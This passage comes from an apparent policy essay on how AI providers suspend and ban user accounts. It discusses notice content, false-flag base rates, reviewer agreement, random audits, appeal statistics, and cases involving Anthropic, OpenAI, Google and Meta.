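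The official commentary on the regulation also lets lenders keep details of their models private. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how that factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An AI provider could likewise name the request that caused a suspension without revealing the request's score or the threshold.

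Credit law is a good model for how specific a reason should be, but it doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is sensitive. A borrower who responds to a refusal by paying off debts becomes a better risk, which is what the lender wants, whereas a banned user may respond by hiding the same conduct more carefully.

The no-fly list is a harder case, because the government keeps much of its evidence secret to protect informants and investigations. It used to answer complaints with letters that neither confirmed nor denied that the person was on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), brought by 13 Americans who could not board flights, Judge Anna Brown ruled that this procedure violated due process. She applied the test from *Mathews* and found a high risk of error, because people could not correct a mistake they did not know about. She suggested an unclassified summary of the reasons, or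 disclosure to a lawyer with security clearance, and did not order the government to hand over classified files.

The government then changed the procedure. Americans it has kept off a flight can now learn whether they are on the list, ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and respond to it. The summary can omit some of the reasons, and the government can decline to provide a summary if it thinks national security requires this. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the new procedure was adequate for the four remaining plaintiffs, even though the government had withheld part of its case from them.

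A summary is a compromise, because people can't rebut an allegation it leaves out. Still, a suspected terrorist can be entitled to more explanation than a web designer who receives a cyber abuse warning. Few of an AI provider's detection methods can be as sensitive as an informant's identity, so a provider should find a summary easier to write than the government does.

### A notice for the security tester

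Suppose that Anthropic suspends the freelance tester who had a furniture retailer's permission to attack its website. A usable notice could be this short:

> We suspended your account on 3 December because we suspect that you broke our rule against attacking computer systems without the owner's permission. On 2 December you asked Claude for code to read customers' orders from a shop's website. The rule allows tests that the owner has authorised. If yours was authorised, please send us the client's name, the dates and scope of the test, and the name of someone at the company who can confirm it. An automated system made this decision. A member of staff will read your reply within two working days. You can still log in to download your data.

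From the notice, the user learns the rule, what she did, and which fact is in dispute. She can answer with one email and her client's phone number. The notice leaves out the classifier, its score, any earlier requests that contributed to the flag, and whether Anthropic linked her to other accounts. A criminal who received it would learn that asking for an exploit can lead to a suspension, which is already clear from the published policy. He might forge a permission letter, but the reviewer can find the shop's number independently and call to check.

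Anthropic deliberately leaves out of the notice whether it reported her to the police. It would be kind to tell her it had not, but if the company did so in every innocent case, users who had been reported could infer it from the omission. If Anthropic tells a user about a referral, it has to do so separately and later.

Most of the notice can be a template, with blanks for the rule, the date, the conduct and the evidence that would help. Article 17 of the DSA already requires much of this from online services that host users' content in the EU. The blank for the conduct may be the most useful part, because a person or system has to fill it in before the account closes. In horiyuko157's case, if the report is accurate, the entry would have been "built a tool for editing web pages", and a reviewer who saw those words next to "cyber abuse" would have had good reason not to send the warning.

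## Consistency between cases and the rate of error

A good notice lets the freelance security tester dispute her own suspension, but she can't learn from it whether Anthropic took no action against another tester who made the same request. Only the provider can compare the two cases. A public agency that treated them differently would have to explain why, but an AI provider would often struggle to do so because software made the first decision in both cases and may have recorded only a score.

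### When software decides first

A classifier is consistent in a narrow sense, since the same text and settings will normally produce the same score. But users rarely type exactly the same thing. Suppose a provider suspends anyone whose request scores above 0.90. One tester's request scores 0.91 and another's scores 0.89, perhaps because the second tester called the shop "my client". The provider has treated two nearly identical cases differently, and the scores don't show why.

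A classifier can also treat different cases alike. An attacker and a security tester may ask for the same exploit in the same words. Only the tester has the system owner's permission, and the conversation usually doesn't show this.

When engineers retrain a classifier or move its threshold, a request that was allowed on Monday can lead to a suspension on Tuesday, even though the usage policy has not changed. The U.S. Supreme Court expects a government agency that changes position to show that it knows it is doing so. An AI provider may not know that its position has changed unless someone has compared the new classifier's decisions with the old one's.

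Human reviewers are also inconsistent, since some are stricter or more tired than others. But their mistakes tend to vary from reviewer to reviewer, while a classifier that misjudges one person makes the same mistake about everyone who resembles them.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

A hypothetical provider has 100 million users, of whom 0.1 per cent, or 100,000, are abusive. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 95,000 abusers and 99,900 innocent users. The provider could truthfully advertise that 99.9 per cent of innocent users are not flagged, even though about 51 per cent of the users it flags are innocent.

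In general, if b is the share of users who are abusive, d the share of abusers the detector catches and f the share of innocent users it flags, then:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

When b is very small, innocent users outnumber abusive ones by so much that even a tiny f produces more false flags than true ones. In this example, a flagged user has only a 49 per cent chance of being abusive. That is well below the 80 per cent needed to ban a suspected spammer when a mistake costs an innocent user $400, but more than enough to suspend a user immediately over suspected malware.

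Some kinds of abuse are much rarer than 0.1 per cent. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 per cent of 250,000 conversations with Claude contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is roughly five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double that figure. At the reported rate, a million such conversations would contain about 20 violations. The imaginary detector would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other conversations, so about 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

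A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that innocent users who fail the first check are no more likely than other innocent users to fail the second. The table assumes that every second check confirms 95 per cent of the abusers who reach it.

| Second check | Abusers still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
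| None | 95,000 | 99,900 | 51% |
| Equally accurate, fully independent detector | 90,250 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Reviewer who wrongly confirms 10% of false flags | 90,250 | 9,990 | 10% |
| Detector that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 90,250 | 49,950 | 36% |

Providers are unlikely to achieve fully independent detectors. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably both misclassify a recruiter's batch of CVs that mention "exploit development". A human reviewer is closer to independent, but less so if they can see that the classifier is 97 per cent confident. Providers can easily avoid this influence by hiding the score until the reviewer has decided.

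The second check also lets 4,750 more abusers go, and it takes human reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 194,900 flags would take about 16,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten people. That seems affordable for a company with 100 million users. But Anthropic averaged about 63,000 bans a day in the first half of 2026, and reviewing them all at that speed would take about 650 people working eight hours every day. Many of those accounts were presumably throwaways, so it would make sense to start with paying customers and accounts that people have used for years.

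### A flag that spreads to other services

The calculation counts every false flag as one lost account, but some accounts hold much more than others. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had been trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI.

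Google restored the account within a day. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said AI usage had nothing to do with it. So this was not a usage-policy case, but the developers' fear was reasonable, because a Google ban may take away more than a Claude ban does, including someone's photos, documents and the email address they use to reset passwords for other accounts.

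Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained the same weekend that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel's suspension from the programme that pays creators. He didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, though people exaggerated the story as they repeated it.

When services are linked like this, the same suspicion leads to very different penalties for different people, depending on how much they rely on one company. The provider should therefore require stronger evidence when the user would lose more. If 80 per cent certainty is enough to ban a suspected spammer when a mistaken ban costs an innocent user $400, the provider should be about 98 per cent sure when it costs $4,000.

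A simpler solution is to limit the penalty. Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity before disabling only that service. Suspected hijacking is harder, because a thief who controls someone's email can quickly take over everything else, so locking the whole account may protect its owner. A locked-out owner mostly needs a fast way back in, and Google promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message.

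Noah's quick recovery was a kind of inconsistency. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind, whereas most people have only the appeal form. Belo, the company that lost access to Claude for 15 hours, also got it back after its chief executive complained publicly.

### Bans after identity checks

A mistake that mainly affects one group is harder to notice, because each member knows only their own case. In October 2026, Russian passport holders reported losing their Claude accounts after completing Anthropic's identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) draws on a report by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, which found complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram.

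A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa reported losing a Claude account immediately after submitting a Russian passport. The subscriber used Claude for work and had paid two days earlier. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. A user in Georgia shared an explanation, apparently from Anthropic, that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations and said staff had confirmed them. Nobody has established that the message is genuine.

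Anthropic had not confirmed what caused the bans. Its help page lists the reasons it may ban an account after verification, which include creating the account from an unsupported location but not the user's nationality. New Zealand is a supported country. If the company is excluding Russian citizens wherever they live, it is applying a rule it has not published.

There are other explanations. Anthropic may ask people for identification because its systems have already flagged them, in which case some would have lost their accounts whatever passport they showed. A Russian passport might also trigger another check of where someone opened the account, which could have been Russia. People who passed the identity check with a Russian passport had no reason to post about it.

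Anthropic could find out whether its identity checks are fair by comparing ban rates for Russian passport holders in supported countries with those for other verified users who had similar accounts. If it had banned 40 out of 1,000 in the first group and 10 out of 1,000 in the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who people are, which protects users' privacy but may also rule out this comparison. It would be worth making an exception for anonymous counts by issuing country.

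The overall error rate won't reveal such a problem. Suppose that 50,000 of the imaginary provider's innocent users belong to a group that its detector wrongly flags ten times as often as everyone else. That adds 450 false flags to the 99,900, and the overall rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 0.1005 per cent, a change that nobody reading a transparency report would notice.

### Exceptions for government customers

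Providers also treat some customers differently on purpose. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions to the usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the policy also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

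An exception for armies and intelligence agencies can be consistent, because they have legal powers that private people lack. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would give the same terms to a similar agency, because the company doesn't list its exceptions. Supervision also differs. The freelance tester would normally have to let Anthropic keep her session data, whereas Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits in its contract by technical means.

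In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a much larger exception. It wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

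On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a defence production law to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

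The courts have since split. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court also found the designation arbitrary and held that the company should have had a chance to respond first. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after two of the three actions it was defending, and *Chenery* (1943) had rejected reasons supplied after the fact.

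On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader law from 2018. The majority read that law to cover any supplier able to manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever the supplier's motives. It also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

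That second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The practical damage will be hard to undo whatever the court decides. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September and expected to move the rest that month.

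Anthropic did hold its most powerful customer to two of its rules, and other providers will have noticed how much that hurt the company. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. A presidential memo in June also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that the military depends on. A provider that caught a military user breaking its policy would apparently need that approval to suspend the user's access.

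Anthropic objects that the Pentagon acted before hearing its side, but Anthropic's own consumer terms let it cut off users' access without notice.

Providers could make government exceptions easier to judge by publishing a register that lists the kind of agency, the rule relaxed, the safeguards and the date for each one. Some details would have to stay secret, but providers can evidently disclose the broad terms, since the District Court's order made those of the Pentagon's exception public.

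### Examples, precedents and agreement tests

A provider can make its decisions more consistent for ordinary users by publishing anonymized examples. "A recruiter pasted in CVs that mentioned exploit development, and we found no violation" would tell users more than another paragraph of policy. But the provider chooses the examples and will be tempted to publish the easy ones. It also can't publish cases that would show criminals exactly where the limit is.

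Reviewers inside the company can keep a written record of their decisions in difficult cases and either follow it or explain why not, as courts do with precedent. But a bad early decision can bind later reviewers, so a senior reviewer needs the power to overrule it openly.

A classifier's decisions won't automatically match precedents, but engineers can use precedents as a test. Before they switch to a new version, they run it on, say, 10,000 cases that reviewers have already decided. If 300 outcomes change, someone has to judge whether each change is an improvement. This review is the nearest equivalent to the explanation an agency owes when it changes position.

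A provider can test how consistent its reviewers are by giving two of them the same files without letting either see the other's answers. The raw agreement rate can make them look more consistent than they are, because some agreement would occur by chance. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 files, both find a violation in 900, both clear 20, and disagree about the other 80, with each clearing 40 that the other would punish. They agree on 92 per cent of the files, but since each finds a violation in 94 per cent, they would agree on about 89 per cent by chance.

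Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.29 is poor. Of the 100 users whom at least one reviewer would have cleared, both reviewers cleared only 20. For the other 80, the outcome depended on which reviewer handled the case. Even a high kappa would not show that the decisions were correct, because reviewers trained on the same mistaken guidance can make the same errors.

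### Quality control and random audits

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), Jerry Mashaw, the critic of the *Mathews* test, studied this problem in the American disability benefits programme, where examiners decided more than a million claims a year, mostly from paper files. Mashaw thought that hearings, the focus of lawyers who wanted fairer decisions, did little to improve the system as a whole, because a judge who reversed one refusal did not teach the examiners how to handle the next thousand claims. Hearing judges also differed widely in how often they granted benefits.

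Mashaw looked instead to management. An agency can write clear instructions, train its examiners, check a sample of finished decisions and send the errors back to the people who made them. He called this ideal "bureaucratic rationality" and considered it a form of justice as well as a way to save money. This approach suits AI providers, since they make even more decisions than the disability programme did and already store the records. It also answers much of Evelyn Douek's criticism that lawyers fix individual results and leave the system unchanged.

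In the early 1980s, the agency running the disability programme concentrated its reviews on the judges who granted the most claims. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court found that judges could reasonably have felt pressure to grant fewer. Auditing only the accounts left open will similarly push a provider's reviewers towards banning people, while auditing only bans will push them towards leniency.

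The audit itself can be surprisingly small. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, a provider needs a random sample of about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating an error rate of about 1 per cent to within half a percentage point requires a sample of about 1,520 decisions. The sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the provider made, so the same sample size would do for 100,000 bans or for Anthropic's 11.4 million. One person spending half an hour on each decision could check the sample in less than five months.

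The auditors would expect to find about 15 errors. With so few, the formula slightly understates the uncertainty, and a more exact calculation puts the true rate between roughly 0.55 and 1.6 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the margin would grow to about 1.5 percentage points, which is still precise enough to show that the company has a serious problem. A provider that wanted equally precise separate estimates for ten groups of users, for instance by nationality, would need a sample of about 15,200 decisions.

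Random sampling is nearly useless for finding the abusers a detector missed. In the imaginary company, there are 5,000 of them among 99.8 million unflagged users, so the auditors would need about 13 samples of 1,520 users each to expect to find one. Tracing outside reports of fraud or hacking back to accounts would work better.

Auditors can also repeat the first reviewer's mistake if they see only the conversation that the reviewer saw, because they will not learn that the furniture shop had authorised the test. They should write to the user and ask in at least some of the sampled cases. They should also not report to the team whose work they are checking.

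An audit does little for most of the people who were wronged. If 1 per cent of 11.4 million bans were mistakes, 114,000 people would have lost their accounts unfairly, and the audit would find about 15 of them. The provider can help more of them by looking for what the 15 have in common. If nine were recruiters flagged by the same classifier for the same phrase, staff could search for every account it closed for that phrase and reopen the ones closed by mistake, without waiting for their owners to complain.

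## Appeals inside the company

When a provider bans a user by mistake, the user usually has to point it out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept appeals, but none promises every user a human reviewer or an answer by a fixed date. In June 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had wrongly suspended some accounts and restored them in bulk, but several users who had already appealed complained that they still could not access their accounts.

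### Filing an appeal

Anthropic asks banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Google users also log in first. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, they then see an explanation and can select "Start Appeal". OpenAI prefers users to follow a link in the email that announced the ban. It has a web form for people who can't open that email, and a support chat for people who never received it.

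Each route can fail. A hacking victim who has lost control of their email may be unable to log in, and several OpenAI users report never receiving an email. The procedures are also meant for account holders, so a shopper with a complaint about a store's chatbot has to take it to the store.

OpenAI asks appellants for their user and organisation ID numbers, any relevant context, and the steps they have taken to fix the problem. It asks for further details only from victims of hacking, who should say when they think it happened and, if someone ran up charges, give the dates, the amounts and the last four digits of the card. Hacking victims therefore know exactly what to send, but the recruiter whose CVs mentioned "exploit development" would have had to guess what counted as "relevant context".

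OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by sending "manifestly unfounded notices". Spammers could flood an appeals desk, but users who don't know what they are accused of can't easily judge whether their own appeals are unfounded.

Users can appeal warnings too. Anthropic takes these appeals by email. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* directs people to the same link and form as for a ban, and requests the same card details. A mistaken warning is worth contesting even though the account stays open, because an uncorrected one could help to justify a later ban. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that they may lose the account, which can happen after repeated misuse.

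When Anthropic puts a whole organisation on hold, a member can log in and click "Request a review" next to the organisation's name. But that member may not know what a colleague did. Anthropic would learn more by telling the organisation's administrator what looked unusual and asking for a reply.

### Reviewers, deadlines and data

Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the company's detection systems and also investigates appeals. An engineer who built a classifier is badly placed to judge whether it made a mistake, but a large team can give the appeal to someone else. *Goldberg* required little more, excluding only officials who had taken part in the decision under review.

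OpenAI stated in its report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. In May 2026, it wrote more cautiously that it "may reassess" a decision in light of what the user provides. Google mentions a reviewer only for second appeals. It considers up to two appeals for some violations and tells users about the limit before they file, whereas some OpenAI users learned from the rejection itself that they could not appeal again.

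Anthropic sets no deadline for its replies and has warned that they are slower than normal because of a recent launch and a growing volume of email. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible". OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) is more specific: the company aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, or longer if they are complex. A two-week wait is tolerable for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals, but it could last as long as a freelance security tester's entire contract.

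Users normally stay locked out during an appeal. Locking the account before hearing the appeal is right in dangerous domains, but it makes access to the user's files more urgent. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, with some restrictions. Google may offer a download, but not always in cases involving hijacking, which its software suspected when it disabled the developer Noah's account. OpenAI's staff have directed people to its Privacy Portal. One user reports in *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026) that the portal gave no export option because the account was deactivated, and that support then sent a general article about exporting data.

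If a Google user's appeal fails and they take no further action, Google will permanently disable the account and consider deleting it. Anthropic doesn't refund subscribers banned for a violation, so those who lose an appeal also lose what they paid for the rest of their subscription.

### OpenAI's June suspensions

OpenAI reported the June problem on its status page as it unfolded. A copy by the monitoring service Pingoru, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), lists the times. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC on 5 June and announced just under two hours later that "an issue" had caused some accounts to be incorrectly suspended. It declared every service recovered at 16:09 but kept working on the problem. It reported at 19:09 that it had restored access, found more affected users at 21:19, and closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning.

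Another tracker's copy, Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), gives the duration as 2 hours 42 minutes because it counts only up to the first "resolved". The incident lasted 16 hours 50 minutes if counted up to the last update.

OpenAI confirmed its mistake, restored access and emailed the people affected. It said it was repairing their subscriptions and credits. OpenAI's updates didn't include the cause or the number of accounts affected. All the information about how the appeals went comes from users and from replies that OpenAI's staff posted on its forum.

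The most serious complaint is in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), by an American living in the Baltics. Madbaron appealed immediately and received what looked like an automatic rejection. According to Madbaron, OpenAI later told everyone to wait and then restored the accounts of people who had not appealed. Support told Madbaron it could not override a final appeal decision, and sympathised with users whose appeals it had "reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

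An OpenAI employee replied on the forum and dated the mass suspension to 5 July, evidently a slip for 5 June, the date on the status page. The employee then wrote that Madbaron's ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually. Madbaron thought the ban came on a Thursday, which was 4 June, but also remembered OpenAI's message as coming later the same day, which points to 5 June. Even a ban on 4 June could have had the same cause as the mass suspension, because the status page shows when OpenAI started investigating, not when the fault began.

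Other users say they were banned on the day itself. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reports getting the ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection. An OpenAI employee suggested appealing again. When rvarella replied that the system would not allow it, the employee checked the records, said the outcome stood and closed the thread. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917 gives the time of the ban as 17:53 UTC on 5 June, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI first declared its services recovered. The thread's title says 6 June, which was already the date in East Asia. Kanon0917 appealed by email for days without a reply.

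OpenAI may have been right to ban these three people, since a company of its size presumably closes some accounts for real violations every day, including 5 June. But all three had good reason to want a careful review, and OpenAI told two of them that they had already had one. Zeppeli (*OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*) lost an account after the incident had closed and says a second appeal failed instantly. An employee who saw the forum post then passed the case to a specialised team, but by then Zeppeli had moved to another provider.

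More complaints followed around 25 June. OpenAI's status entry for that day, *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), concerns subscriptions and does not mention suspended accounts. In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, Haruhi968 (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission about wrongly suspended accounts as if it referred to 25 June, but OpenAI wrote it on 5 June. However, at least one of the later bans was a mistake, since OpenAI apologised to a user for it. That user had paid on 7 June and lost access on 25 June (*Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*). The account came back on the free plan, so the user lost about 12 days of a paid month.

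Haruhi968 received a template rejection on 30 June saying that OpenAI would consider no further requests. An AI agent closed the support case as a duplicate. A new appeal on 5 July failed within seconds, too quickly for anyone to have read it, but OpenAI had already said it would not consider another request. Users in the Pro 20x thread say OpenAI rejected their first appeals immediately or within ten minutes, which is harder to explain given its earlier assurance that people review appeals.

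*Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* reports that OpenAI wrongly rejected an appeal four days after the ban, saying the 180-day period for appealing had already passed. The same user points out that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can open files in a project folder without the user choosing each one. A classifier might therefore flag a log or a test file that the user never typed or even read. A reviewer can discover this only by checking where the text came from.

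People whose appeals succeed have little reason to post on a help forum, so these threads can't show how often appeals fail. They do suggest that OpenAI corrected its mistake better in bulk than through individual appeals, as Evelyn Douek's criticism of case-by-case justice would lead us to expect. OpenAI could have combined the two approaches by checking all recently refused appeals against its list of affected accounts. Courts can often reopen a final judgment when important new evidence turns up, and discovering a fault in its own system gives a provider a similar reason to reopen refused appeals.

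The complaints resumed in November. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a subscriber whose account OpenAI closed on 7 November over a supposed link to another account it had closed. The subscriber denied having any other account and appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. Users have almost no way to disprove a link to an account that isn't named. If the provider withholds the name to protect its methods, its reviewer has to test the link on the user's behalf, for example by checking whether the two accounts merely shared an office network.

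Some appeals work, though slowly. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, describes how OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

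Anthropic publishes better evidence of how often appeals succeed. The table combines the counts in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with those in two later editions of its Transparency Hub, and adds the percentages.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
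| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In each of these periods, Anthropic received three to four appeals for every 100 bans. The figure was slightly higher in the first half of 2025, when it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have started making more mistakes, but the share would also rise if its reviewers had become more careful or more lenient, or if it had banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as living in an unsupported country.

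Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts, receives 5,000 appeals and reverses 250 bans. It has reversed 5 per cent of the appealed bans and 0.25 per cent of all bans. Neither percentage measures how many of the 100,000 bans were wrong.

Let W be the number of wrong bans, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r the share of those appeals in which the reviewer spots the mistake. If the provider never reinstates someone who did break the rules, then:

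reversals = W × a × r

A provider that bans 100,000 users and reverses 250 of the bans on appeal would publish the same statistics at very different error rates. If 90 per cent of the wrongly banned users appeal and the reviewer recognises the mistake in 95 per cent of their cases, 250 reversals imply about 290 wrong bans, or 0.3 per cent. If only 5 per cent appeal and the reviewer recognises the mistake in a quarter of their cases, 250 reversals imply 20,000 wrong bans, or 20 per cent.

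A low overturn rate can mean that the bans were accurate, or that the reviewers approve whatever the classifier did. A company that rejected every appeal unread would report a rate of zero. A company could instead raise the rate by making its appeal form so tedious that only people with overwhelming evidence finish it. OpenAI admitted that it had mistakenly suspended the accounts it restored in bulk in June, but its overturn rate would omit those whose owners had not appealed.

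Overturns do give a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so it had presumably made at least about that many mistakes, minus any bans it lifted out of leniency. To estimate the total, it would need to audit a random sample of its bans. It could estimate r separately by having new reviewers judge a sample of rejected appeals without knowing the earlier decisions.

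OpenAI reports complaints from EU users in spreadsheets attached to its DSA reports. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and counts two actions against the same piece of content separately. The suspension totals therefore include people who never lost access, and a reversal rate based on those totals would mix withdrawn warnings with restored accounts.

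### Meta's AI reviewers

SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports, quotes a Meta executive's estimate from January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. More recently, Meta put its wrongful removals at under 0.1 per cent of a quarter's Facebook and Instagram content. The newer figure is much lower partly because it is a share of everything people posted, not just of what Meta removed.

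Neither number covers closed accounts, which drew the angriest complaints. In June 2025, Meta permanently disabled the Instagram account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. She had spent nine years building the account for her business, and she appealed within minutes. Meta rejected the appeal. Meta apologised and restored the account only after the broadcaster ABC News asked about it.

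In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would do more of the work of judging violations and handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the company later laid off thousands of staff, including some who had done that work. That same month, Camille Hanson, who taught English online with her husband to nearly a million followers, learned that Meta had flagged their accounts for deletion over fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

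Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026 when Meta banned her. Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she thought would let her talk to a human, but she got a chatbot, which told her she had reached her limit of support interactions. Nobody outside Meta knows why it banned her, though she suspects that someone had tried to hack her account.

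Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the company's new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If he is right, Meta may have good reason to let AI make the first decision. But the new tools still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that staff would have made, and the people affected need an appeal as much as before. A system that is good at spotting violations also won't necessarily notice its own errors, particularly if it looks at the same evidence twice.

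After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney had evidence that Meta had missed in its first decision. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only when the Times intervened. Like Archer and Belo, she needed publicity to reach someone who could review the facts and act on them.

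### What a real appeal needs

A user who appeals a ban needs a decision from someone who, at a minimum, did not make or approve the ban and does not see the classifier's confidence before forming a view. Software could reopen accounts in obvious cases, such as a ban that matches a known fault, and pass the rest to staff. Only staff would then reject appeals, so human time would go where a mistake does the most harm. Article 20 of the DSA already restricts purely automated decisions on complaints for some services.

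The reviewer also needs to see the conversation, the reason for the flag, the account's history and whatever the user has sent. For a coding agent, that includes a record of which files the agent opened on its own initiative. A reviewer who sees only a score and a label such as "cyber abuse" cannot check the user's explanation.

The reviewer must be able to reverse the decision and repair its effects, which includes restoring lost subscription time and removing any warning from the record. The OpenAI employees who answered Madbaron and rvarella were polite and apparently read the records, but they could not change the outcome. Support staff without that power can explain the appeal process, but a reply from them does not count as an appeal.

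A deadline matters because a late reversal may not help the user much. Two working days would be reasonable for a paying customer who cannot work, and OpenAI's target of 10 business days might be enough for casual users. If the provider misses the deadline in a low-risk case, it could restore access until it decides. For suspected malware or weapons work, it should keep access suspended and pass the case to a more senior reviewer.

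Finally, the answer to an appeal should address what the user wrote. Anthropic could tell the freelance security tester, "We called your client, who had not authorised the test," and the tester would then be able to correct it if it had called the wrong shop. A reply of "The original decision stands" gives the tester nothing specific to correct, and Anthropic could send it without having called anyone.

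The workload of reviewing appeals looks manageable. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 70 people working eight hours every day. Spending five minutes on every ban would take about 650. Better notices might lead to more appeals, since users would know what to contest, but they would also make each appeal quicker to decide.

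## What the law already requires of providers

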